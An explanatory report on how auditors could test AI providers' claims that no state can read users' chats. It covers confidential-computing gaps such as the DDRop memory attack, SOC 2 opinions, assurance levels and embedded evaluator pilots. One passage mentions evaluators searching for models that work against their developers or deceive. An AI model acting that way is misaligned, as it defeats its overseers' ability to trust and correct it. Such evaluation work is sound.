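Public code lets outsiders look for flaws, but few professionals have been paid to do so. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that NEAR AI and similar providers use, a 2025 review of a shared component. Four volunteer reviews of another service, Venice, including one by Miller, missed a weakness that could have let anyone who controlled Venice's servers read the model's answers.

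Kang's research group audited six TEE-based AI systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. Some systems passed verification even though they ran a different model from the one the user had approved. Others gave no evidence that the CPU and the GPU had worked on the same request. Kang adds that an approved program could return the correct answer and still write the prompt to a log outside the TEE.

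The measurement may also leave out part of the running code, because the chip measures what the server loads at the start and the server can add more later. ANSSI explains that each piece of software therefore has to verify the next one before starting it. In October 2025 the agency found that no cloud company's confidential virtual machines (protected software-defined computers) let customers check this whole chain. An auditor also has to confirm that the provider uses the TEE, since Phala's breached server was running in a mode that bypassed it.

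### Physical access: TEE.fail and DDRop

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reported that their device, built from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000, could observe all the memory traffic in a modern server. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs. Anyone who obtains an attestation key this way can sign false reports that pass a user's checks.

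AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside its product's scope. Intel held a similar position, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change it.

TEE.fail only read the data passing to and from memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module can discard new data before the module stores them. The processor then reads the old data and treats them as current. Memory encryption doesn't detect this because it keeps data secret but doesn't check that they are current.

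The attacker needs control of the server's system software and one brief visit to install the board. The parts cost $159 for each device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. After the visit, the attack runs entirely in software. DDRop affects both Intel's and AMD's TEEs, but De Meulemeester and colleagues got their strongest results against TDX, Intel's system for protecting virtual machines.

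| Result on Intel TDX | Default mode | Optional stricter mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's protected memory | Yes | Not shown |
| Make the attacker's own virtual machine attest as trusted software | Yes | Yes |

After copying a victim's memory, the attackers could restore the original data, and the victim's attestation looked the same as before. An auditor who repeated the check every hour would not have detected the copying.

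The stricter mode is worth switching on, but it would not stop an attacker who diverted prompts to a rogue machine with a forged measurement. The public log would not help either, because the forged measurement would match an approved entry.

De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about the attack before publishing it. The manufacturers have an engineering reason to leave such attacks out of scope, since proving that every value in a large memory is current takes extra work. ANSSI notes that a later version of Intel's older TEE, SGX, gave up memory integrity for better performance and more flexible use of memory.

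Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a customer who worries about other tenants, or about a dishonest administrator who never enters the data centre. It is a serious gap for a customer who wants protection from the cloud provider, because the provider has physical access to the servers. Yet ANSSI observes that vendors often present confidential computing as equal to running the software on the customer's own premises.

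Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes how someone who controls an AMD server's system software can read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, lets such a person extract data from protected virtual machines, and AMD has assigned the flaw an official identifier. Neither attack falls under the manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with new firmware, and a device can reject a server that reports an old version. These measures don't protect against a state that finds a flaw before the manufacturer does.

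### A genuine report from another machine

An attestation identifies the software but may not prove that the user is connected to the machine that signed it. Someone who controls how traffic is routed could let the user's device verify an honest server and then receive the data on a different one.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of this problem in attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard encryption for internet connections. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none of the seven methods the researchers examined for binding the attestation report to the connection prevented a relay. The attacker needs a compromised machine and a way to divert the user's connection to it.

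The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing and Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems. It has an official vulnerability number and a high severity rating. A working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is using formal verification in its work on a new protocol. Until there is a fix, an auditor who confirms that a server's report is genuine should also test whether users' data can end up on another machine.

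### The company that certifies the chips

ANSSI treats manufacturers, their suppliers and anyone able to coerce them as one category of attacker, and notes that confidential computing explicitly excludes this category from its threat model. A chip maker that certified a false key would defeat every check the user's device runs, because the device has no independent way to recognise a genuine chip.

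Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of Apple's design, argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple also writes the program on the phone that performs the check. A government that could compel Apple to change iCloud's encryption might also try to compel a change here. Business customers of other providers can reduce part of this risk by writing their own checking software, but they still depend on the chip maker's certificate.

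*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues the opposite, claiming that a subpoena can't compel a provider to hand over users' queries. That holds for text the company can't read but, as with user-held keys, an order could instead require the company to change its software. The public log helps here because devices would reject the new version unless the company listed it, and outsiders could then examine it. A secret order to change the software would therefore leave a public trace, unlike an order to search an ordinary database.

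If a government ordered the chip maker to certify a machine that falsely reports an approved measurement, nothing new would appear in the log. No government is publicly known to have done this. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all US companies, so a French ministry that wants protection from the US government gains less from attestation than one concerned about China. SC Media reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is among those questioning whether confidential computing can deliver digital sovereignty.

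### Data outside the protected part

The NEAR AI intruder moved from the model server to other systems and downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users and, for some, their plan and balance. NEAR AI also ran 18 older AI agents outside its TEEs, and the intruder took their chat histories, settings and logs. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys. Those users could not have learned of the risk by checking the model server's attestation, because it covered none of this data.

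A company needs account and billing details to charge its customers, and these show who uses the service and how much. Network traffic also shows when a device connects and roughly how much it sends. A state might find it useful to learn that a nuclear engineer had opened an account with a foreign provider, even without reading any prompts.

Safety monitoring also sends some information out of the protected area. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which accompanies Private Inference, the company receives the category and severity of an alert but not the text. An auditor should list each such signal and ask who can read it and how long the company keeps it.

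Attestation does very little to protect staff data. A company could run its personnel system in a TEE, but personnel officers would still have to open the files. A state could recruit one of them or steal their login, and the chip would still correctly report that the approved software was running.

### Which attackers can use which gap

RAND's operational capacity scale (OC1 to OC5) gives a rough way to rank these gaps. The placements below are estimates, since RAND did not grade these attacks.

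| Gap | What the attacker needs | Lowest likely capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Account data outside the TEE | An ordinary break-in | OC1 or OC2 |
| Known flaw in approved software | A server that the provider hasn't yet updated | OC2 |
| Unknown flaw in approved software | Months of skilled work | OC3 |
| DDRop | Control of the system software and a brief visit | OC3 for an insider, OC4 for outsiders |
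| Relay | A compromised machine and control of the connection | OC3 for an insider, OC4 for outsiders |
| Unknown flaw in the chip | Specialist research and control of the system software | OC3 or OC4 |
| False certificates or tampered chips | Access to the manufacturer or its suppliers | OC5, or a legal order |

In a physical attack, reaching the servers is harder than building or paying for the equipment. DDRop was developed by nine researchers, about the size of an OC3 team, who have published the designs and code, so the next team can start from a working device. If one board per server were enough, the parts for 1,000 servers would cost about $159,000, well within an OC4 budget of $10 million.

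De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways to gain physical access to the servers. A state could recruit a technician who has access to the racks, or tamper with the equipment during delivery. Where local law allows it, a government could compel the data centre to let its officers in. Physical access may be the easiest route for the government of the country where the servers are, because it can use its police powers instead of breaking in. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of the countries where the servers are located and those the hardware passed through.

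TEEs are still useful against weaker attackers. Most of the 90 people counted earlier as able to read flagged conversations could deploy code. With attested software, an engineer would have to publish the fingerprint of a program that copied prompts before deploying it. ANSSI also recommends confidential computing as an extra layer of defence, but advises customers not to rely on it against a hostile provider that carries out targeted, active attacks.

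### Proving that the software keeps nothing

One reply to the problem of flawed software is to prove mathematically that it can't leak. Kang describes two such systems.

Verity runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Verity's proofs establish that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns only through the encrypted channel of the customer who asked. This rules out a failure in which the server carelessly reuses memory holding intermediate results from Alice's medical question, so that traces of her question affect Bob's answer.

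Kang's group developed Bastion with the company Intrinsic Technologies. Bastion proves that the compiled version of llama2.c, an existing program for running language models, can't create, change or delete files and can write its output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any set of weights with the layout of Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

Such proofs are much stronger evidence about retention than sampling is, because they cover every run that satisfies their assumptions. Combined with attestation, they also apply to the program that is actually running. Someone who tried to prove a similar property for SGLang would probably have found the flaw that the NEAR AI intruder used.

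Bastion's proof doesn't cover what another program does with the output after it leaves the private channel. Both systems also assume that the chip runs the program correctly and keeps its memory secret, and DDRop and SKYFALL undermine that assumption. The seL4 proof failed to rule out Spectre because it relied on the same assumption.

Scale is another obstacle. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, so Qwen3-0.6B is at least several hundred times smaller. Parameter count may not be the main difficulty, since Bastion's proof holds for any parameter values. A leading developer's software also has to split one model across many GPUs, serve thousands of customers at once and change often, all of which make a proof harder. The two systems show that verified non-retention is possible, but an auditor can't yet demand it from a large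 provider.

### Guarding the building

If physical access defeats the hardware, the provider can secure the building. ANSSI advises customers who face a hostile host to use dedicated machines at a site they control, or to choose a provider they trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's recommendations for model weights at SL4 and SL5 also call for TEEs protected against physical attack.

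An auditor can check how many people could carry out DDRop alone, since the attack requires both control of the system software and access to the rack. Suppose 30 people control the software, 25 have access to the rack, and 4 have both. Each of those 4 could carry out the attack alone. If the company separates the roles, a state has to recruit two people or combine one recruit with a remote break-in.

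The auditor can also ask for a register that links each chip's identifier to its rack, and inspect a random sample. If users' devices accept only registered chips, an attacker can't use a key extracted from a server bought elsewhere. An inspector who opens a server might notice an extra circuit board, but a memory module altered before delivery would be much harder to recognise.

These checks rely on the older kind of attestation, an auditor's report. Apple (2025) has published one on the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute servers for use, covering July 2024 to July 2025. A user's phone can verify a server's certificate, but hardware can't prove that Apple issued certificates only to untampered machines, because that depends on people and procedures.

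### Using several manufacturers

A system could also require chips from two manufacturers to approve the software before releasing a key. If a state had an independent 5% chance of compromising each manufacturer (an illustrative figure), it would have a 0.25% chance of compromising both.

This works for stored data but not for a live prompt, because the model has to process readable text somewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider methods of computing on encrypted data too immature for AI at this scale. If a server combines one company's processor with another's GPU and both chips handle the readable prompt, a state needs to defeat only one of them. With the same 5% figures, its chance of success rises to about 9.8%.

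The two chances may not be independent either. DDRop works against both Intel and AMD because both companies' memory encryption lacks the same guarantee, and one government has legal power over both. A second manufacturer from another country would help more against legal orders than a second American one, but it would give another state power over part of the system.

### A data centre built to resist states

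RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes redesigning the whole facility to reach SL5, the security level meant to withstand the most capable states. The design covers user data as well as model weights. It divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, hardware links that carry information in only one direction. RAND also calls for formally verifying the protocols between those parts and using components with as few features as possible, so that there is less to attack and check.

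Combining restricted physical access, fixed software and limited connectivity addresses several of attestation's gaps. Restricted access makes it harder to install a device like DDRop's, and fixed software gives auditors time to study a version before it changes. Limited connectivity gives an intruder who finds a flaw, as the NEAR AI intruder did, fewer routes to other systems.

The same restrictions make the design unsuitable for most services. A public chatbot needs constant connections to millions of devices, and its developer may update it every week. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A foreign ministry could accept software that rarely changes in return for better protection of its diplomats' prompts.

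RAND argues that developers could build such a facility today with proven technology, and recommends that they start detailed design and prototyping. It therefore bases its case for SL5 on engineering analysis, without results from attacks on a working site. Even with this design, the government of the country where the facility stands could use legal orders to demand entry or require the operator to change the software.

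## What an auditor's report certifies

The meaning of an audit opinion, such as the one on Apple's Private Cloud Compute, depends on what the company claimed and what the auditor agreed to examine. Suppose a fictitious developer, Example AI, promises that nobody can read a deleted chat after 30 days. An opinion on that promise has six parts:

1. The assertion is the claim itself, which Example AI's managers put in writing and sign.
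2. The criteria are the standards against which the auditor judges the claim, such as a definition of "deleted" that includes backups.
3. The scope lists the systems, offices and suppliers that the auditor will examine.
4. The period is the time that the opinion covers, for instance January to June 2026.
5. The evidence is what the auditor reads, hears and tests.
6. The conclusion is the auditor's signed judgement.

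The company writes the assertion and normally negotiates the scope and the period, so it can shape the result without hiding anything. If Example AI includes its chat database but leaves out its store of flagged conversations, an auditor who makes no mistakes can still reach a favourable conclusion while flagged chats stay readable for two years. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when people treat a correct finding about one part as if it described the whole company. Their example is a developer with a well-defended public API and poorly protected internal code stores.

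An auditor who finds a serious failure qualifies the opinion or rejects the claim, and one who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to follow the same practice and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two main levels of assurance, neither of which corresponds to a fixed probability. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions and looks for inconsistencies in the records, then reports not being aware of anything that needs correcting. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests enough to state that the claim is correct in all material respects.

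An error is material if it could influence the decisions of someone who relies on the report. Financial auditors often turn this into a numerical threshold, which works better for careless mistakes than for spying. If users delete ten million chats a month and an intruder keeps copies of 40 of them, the error rate is 1 in 250,000. An auditor using a percentage threshold would call that trivial, even if the 40 were all of one dissident's chats. The auditor and the company can avoid this by agreeing beforehand that even one unauthorised reading of a chat is material.

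### SOC 2

Business customers of cloud and AI companies commonly ask for a SOC 2 report. The AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, publishes the criteria for these reports in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only the security category is compulsory. The criteria for disposing of customers' data are mainly in the confidentiality and privacy categories, so a developer can have a SOC 2 report without an auditor having examined its retention claim.

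In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. Both give reasonable assurance. A Type I auditor might confirm that on 30 June Example AI had a deletion program set to run every night. A Type II auditor would pick a sample of nights from January to June and check whether the program ran.

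The samples can be small. Suppose the auditor picks 25 employees who left during the period and finds that the company closed all 25 logins on time. By the sampling formula used earlier, up to about 11% of leavers could have kept a working login. An auditor may also find a failure, list it as an exception and still give a clean opinion, for instance because another control limited the damage. A customer therefore needs to read the list of tests and exceptions as well as the opinion.

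A clean Type II opinion might include this sentence: "In our opinion, the controls that Example AI described were suitably designed and operated effectively, in all material respects, from 1 January to 30 June 2026, to give reasonable assurance that the company met its service commitments under the criteria for security and confidentiality."

| Words in the opinion | What they mean | How a state could still read chats |
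|---|---|---|
| "the controls that Example AI described" | The company's own list of safeguards | By a route for which the company listed no control |
| "operated effectively" | The controls worked in the cases the auditor tested | With a stolen key that the controls accept as genuine |
| "in all material respects" | Small errors don't change the conclusion | By copying only 40 people's chats |
| "from 1 January to 30 June 2026" | The opinion covers nothing later | By breaking in on 1 July |
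| "service commitments" | The company's promises to customers, with their exceptions | With a legal order, which the promises normally exempt |
| "criteria for security and confidentiality" | General standards that set no strength of attacker | With more resources than the company planned for |

A customer usually learns nothing about state adversaries from the sentence. The criteria do require a company to assess the threats it faces, so Example AI could name foreign intelligence services in that assessment. The auditor would then check that Example AI had made the assessment and chosen controls in response, but not whether those controls would stop an intelligence service.

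Another gap is that a company can exclude the controls of a supplier, such as its cloud host, from the examination if it discloses the exclusion. Accountants call this the carve-out method. The auditor then checks how the company supervises the host, and the customer has to obtain the host's own report. Example AI's report would not cover the threat from an engineer at the host whom a state had recruited.

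Accountants can add criteria to a SOC 2 examination, so a developer could ask for an opinion on a claim about state adversaries. The developer might assert that no single employee can open a stored chat outside an approved case, and that a simulated attack starting from a reviewer's account failed to do so. That claim would cover one way a state could use a recruited employee.

### Three rules about evidence

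US agencies have written three sets of rules that go further than SOC 2 in different directions.

| Rules | Date | Who is covered | Treatment of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53A, Revision 5 | Published January 2022 | Federal agencies, and suppliers whose contracts require it | Depends on the controls chosen |
| California's cybersecurity audit regulations | In force 1 January 2026; first reports due 1 April 2028 | Larger businesses that handle many Californians' data | No particular attacker named |
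| Justice Department rule on bulk data | In force 8 April 2025; audit duties from 6 October 2025 | US companies in certain dealings with people linked to six countries | Names the countries |

NIST SP 800-53A is a guide to checking the security controls that the US standards agency lists for federal systems. It describes three methods. To check whether a company closes old accounts, for example, an assessor can examine the account list, interview the administrators, and test the system by trying to log in with an account that should be closed. Each method can be applied at a basic, focused or comprehensive depth. The assessor and the organisation choose which methods to use and at what depth, so a customer told that someone assessed a control "under 800-53A" still has to ask whether anyone tested it.

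California's regulations require an auditor to base findings primarily on specific evidence that the auditor considers appropriate, such as documents, sampling, tests and interviews. Findings may not rest primarily on managers' assertions, which are the easiest kind of evidence to fake. The regulations apply to a business that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. They also apply to one with revenue above about $26 million that handles the personal data of at least 250,000 Californian people or households, or the sensitive data of at least 50,000 people.

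A large AI developer with a popular chatbot would meet the second test. If its 2026 revenue exceeded $100 million, its first audit would cover 2027, and the report would be due by 1 April 2028. Smaller businesses have until 2029 or 2030. The auditor has to consider access controls and the disposal of data on a retention schedule, among other topics. California's privacy law treats employees as consumers, so the audit also covers staff data. But the auditor may be a company employee who reports to an executive outside the security team, and the company sends the regulator only a certification that it completed the audit.

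The Justice Department's rule is the only one of the three aimed at states. It names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries of concern. A US company must meet security requirements written by the cybersecurity agency CISA before it gives people or companies linked to these countries access to large sets of sensitive American data through a job, a supply contract or an investment. Health data counts as a large set if it covers more than 10,000 Americans. The rule could apply to an AI developer that hired a contractor in China to maintain a database of medical chats above that size, even if the developer had removed the names.

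CISA's requirements closely resemble a claim of the form "data D is unreadable by party P". A company that deals with a person linked to a country of concern must prevent that person from getting data that are identifiable, unencrypted or easy to decrypt with commonly available technology. In each year with such dealings, an independent auditor with no link to a country of concern must examine the dealings and the company's compliance. The auditor's report must describe whom the auditor interviewed, which systems they examined, and any weaknesses.

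The rule covers business relationships, so it doesn't apply to break-ins. A developer that has no dealings with the six countries has nothing to audit under the rule, even though Chinese intelligence may be more interested in that developer than in one with a Chinese contractor. The rule also doesn't require audits of access by the US government.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

None of these rules grades an audit by how well it withstands deception. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) partly to do this. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

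| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Treatment of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system through its API, a few internal documents, key staff | Takes the company's statements largely at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Log samples, incident records, internal documents, staff from several teams | Finds carelessness and gaps between policy and practice; assumes no active deception |
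| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Finds most concealment; may miss collusion or compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Designed to detect deliberate deception by well-resourced actors |

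The levels cover four kinds of risk, including the theft of user data. Much of the proposed access is to models, so an auditor checking data claims would need different access in its place. At AAL-2, for example, the auditor might ask for samples of deletion records and permission histories instead of the samples of training logs listed in the proposal's table.

The scale also mainly concerns deception by the company. A state can deceive both the auditor and the company, using methods that AAL-3 doesn't cover. At that level, auditors assume that the monitoring works as intended, so they could miss an intruder who controls the logging system. They also can't detect tampering in the hardware supply chain, such as a memory module altered before delivery.

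A general claim that no state can read a developer's stored chats would therefore need AAL-4. Even at that level, according to Brundage and colleagues, auditors would miss wholly new evasion techniques and unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses of this kind on 5 December 2026. Narrower claims need a lower level of assurance. For example, an auditor at AAL-2 could support the statement that 12 employees had permission to open flagged chats in June and that each sampled visit by those employees had an approved reason.

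In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that some recent assessments had reached AAL-1, that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-4 was infeasible. No developer is publicly known to have passed an AAL-4 audit since. Brundage and colleagues expect that such an audit would probably need government involvement, for legal authority and access to national security information. Government involvement would help against foreign states, but it would also bring one government closer to the data.

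### Criteria that mention states

An auditor also needs criteria that specify which attackers the controls must stop. A company's own standard may exclude the strongest attackers. According to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard for protecting model weights covered state-sponsored programmes only where they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic fully met the standard without learning whether the company could stop a state that targeted it specifically.

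*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft numbered version 0.1, is for systems meant to withstand OC5 operations, the strongest on RAND's scale. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wrote it with advice from security staff at AI developers and former government officials, and wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft is an overlay on NIST's list of controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds or changes. An auditor could therefore use NIST's existing methods for the unchanged controls and would need new tests only for the additions.

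Some of the additions suit data claims well. The draft sets five grades of staff sensitivity, from SenL-1 to SenL-5. People with access to more critical systems face deeper background checks and closer monitoring. Two people must approve critical operations, and two vetted people must work together in the most secure rooms. A developer could apply the same grades to the people who can open stored chats or edit the list of approved readers.

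Thiergart and colleagues set out to protect models, research, and models' inputs and outputs. They include inputs because an attacker could use them to poison a model, and outputs because an attacker could use them to copy it. Neither reason concerns the privacy of the person who typed the prompt, and the draft's list of assets omits personnel files. Like RAND's proposed SL5 data centre, the design is too isolated for a public chatbot. This first draft also concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and leaves many ordinary controls for later. An auditor of data claims would have to add deletion deadlines, rules for backups and a list of permitted readers.

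### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may redact

In a SOC 2 examination, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year. An auditor who reports an embarrassing way to access the data may lose the client, while the users whose chats were exposed have no say in choosing the auditor. Professional rules on independence reduce this pressure but do not remove it. Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of financial ties and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3 and above, they want someone other than the company to pay the auditor.

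In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

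A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme appeared much more restrictive than the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised.

The published terms show how much control the company keeps. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for a six-week project:

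- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks.
- OpenAI reviews and approves the staff whom Transluce sends.
- Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
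- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings and can hear disputes.

The public list of refusals would be especially useful in a data audit. If an auditor asked for the permission history of the backup system and the company refused, customers could see which part of the access-control claim nobody had checked. The list would also have helped with Microsoft's escorts, whose work the Pentagon's reviewers knew about only from Microsoft's description.

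Apollo Research's rule on statements by managers and employees differs from California's. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the pilot's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This encourages the evaluators to look for better evidence. But if a help-desk worker told the team about a shared administrator password and the team found no other proof, OpenAI could keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo would be allowed to disclose that OpenAI had declined.

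Redaction can remove most of the evidence a reader would need to check a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what that evidence contains.

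Neither programme appears to cover user or staff data. Anthropic's evaluators assess the risks of building its models, and METR examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. OpenAI described its first assessments as focused on "alignment and safeguards for models", according to Mowshowitz. For example, Apollo is looking for models that work against their developers, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception. None of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company deletes chats on time or who can open them.

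The evaluators may still see such data. Apollo plans to check how models behave when OpenAI's own staff use them, and records of that use could contain what employees typed. The developers have therefore shown that outsiders can work inside their offices with confidential records. A data audit would also require them to add the retention and access-control claims to the agreed scope and let the auditor choose which data stores and permissions to inspect. So far, OpenAI has proposed the subjects itself. In September it published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

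### The auditor as a target

Giving an auditor deep access creates a security risk. If the auditor maps every data store, lists everyone who can open each one and records every weakness, a state would want to steal the resulting document. The state might find it easier to break into a small audit organisation than into the developer.

Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its paid AI services in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others systematically probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. It called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Neither seems to have required a state's resources, and both happened before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

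The extra risk from auditors can be estimated the same way as the risk from employees. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who could read flagged conversations by themselves from 90 to 12 lowered the yearly chance of a failure from 36% to about 6%. Giving six auditors the same rights as the 12 readers would raise it to about 9%. The audit still greatly reduces the risk if the company acts on it. If the company changes nothing, the audit increases the risk by giving six more people access.

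The number can be even lower, because the auditors rarely need to read real chats. They can search for planted records, and they can check permissions without opening the data.

Auditors work on the company's premises and devices and take away only their conclusions. This removes a state's easiest target, which is evidence stored off site. Brundage and colleagues compare the arrangement to the "clean rooms" in which a prospective buyer's advisers study a company's confidential files before a merger. They also suggest letting one auditor see the permissions and another the encryption keys, so that no single auditor recruited by a state can reveal both.

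During on-site work, a company that supplies the auditor's laptop may be able to see what the auditor searches for, and so may an intruder in the company's network. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the company can't observe or influence. Where that isn't possible, the auditor can draw each sample at random just before testing it, so that anyone watching the preparations learns nothing useful. Evidence held by the company may also change after the auditor leaves, so the auditor can keep a hash of the complete evidence file. The hash reveals practically nothing about a large file but would expose any later alteration.

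Vetting auditors helps protect against a state recruiting them, but it also gives the company a pretext for rejecting people it finds inconvenient. A fair agreement would let the company object only on stated security grounds and require the auditor to publish the number of objections. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private background checks are enough to meet the SL5 threat without government help. An auditor, like the developer, is also subject to secret orders from its own country.

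### What to publish

A detailed report could help attackers even if nobody steals it. If an auditor writes that the backup system in a named data centre keeps no access log, every reader learns where an intruder could go undetected. Some people might conclude that security reports should stay private.

That argument is strong for weaknesses the company hasn't fixed, and applies mainly to moderately capable attackers. An amateur couldn't use much of the detail, and an OC4 team could probably find the backup system unaided. The argument is much weaker for the scope, the criteria and the general result, because a customer needs those to interpret the opinion and they do little to help an attacker.

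Auditors usually write two documents, one public and one confidential. SOC 2 works roughly this way, since the full report is restricted to customers and others who understand the system, while a shorter version, SOC 3, is open to everyone. For Example AI, the public summary could state: "We examined 31 data stores and excluded the cloud host. On 30 June, four stores lacked complete access logs. The company has since corrected all four." A confidential annex would name the stores, explain the evidence and list the routes testers tried.

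Someone other than the company's managers has to read the annex, because otherwise its secrecy protects them as much as the users. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a board committee, and a regulator could also receive a copy. The auditor can publish the annex's hash alongside the summary, so that a regulator can detect whether the company later softened the annex. The annex also needs a deletion date, because a state adversary would want to obtain it.

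A delay before publication is reasonable if the company uses it to repair a weakness. According to Constantin, one of OpenAI's principles is that assessors should allow time for fixes before they publish. The agreement should set a final date, after which the auditor publishes at least how many findings remain unfixed and how serious they are. It should also state what justifies a redaction. Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

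### DigiNotar: an audit that missed a certificate

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the digital documents browsers use to recognise genuine websites. An independent auditor had certified that it met the European standard for such companies. In summer 2011 an intruder took over its systems and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Anyone who held that certificate and could redirect a person's internet traffic could pose as Google and read their email.

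DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July and began cancelling the false certificates. Its parent company later said that an external security audit had concluded at the time that all of them had been cancelled. But in late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning, which led to the discovery that the Google certificate was still valid.

The security firm Fox-IT found that about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the false certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran. A lone hacker claimed credit and nobody has proved who was responsible, but redirecting traffic on that scale inside one country suggests that a state was involved. Fox-IT also found outdated software and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined, which raises doubts about the earlier certification too. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

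The audit failed because the auditors could confirm only that DigiNotar had cancelled every false certificate it knew about. The intruder had tampered with the logs, so the company had no complete list. An auditor who checks that a developer has deleted every copy on its data map can likewise miss copies that the map omits.

### Penalties for false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about its security or privacy. It doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, so the law can apply even to managers who honestly repeated a false claim. A first offence usually leads to an order requiring the company to change its conduct and submit to outside assessments, often for 20 years. Breaking the order can lead to large financial penalties. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million to settle allegations that it had breached its 2011 order by using phone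 numbers collected for security to target advertisements.

The FTC can also pursue the certifier. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked each site every year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled in 2014 for $200,000.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that sells to the US government may owe three times the government's loss if it is proven to have known its claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Employees have a reason to report the fraud because they can receive a share of the money. In 2025 a contracting arm of the Georgia Institute of Technology agreed to pay $875,000, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that included a false security score. According to the Justice Department, the university had calculated the score for a "fictitious" environment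 instead of a real system holding defence information.

Securities regulators have had less success. Russian intelligence compromised software updates from the US company SolarWinds in an operation discovered in December 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company in 2023, partly over a statement on its website about its password rules and access controls. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claim about that statement to proceed. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

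These remedies all work best when a developer's claims are precise enough to test. The developer's lawyers may therefore prefer vaguer wording, so a regulator or large customer who wants a testable claim may have to require one.
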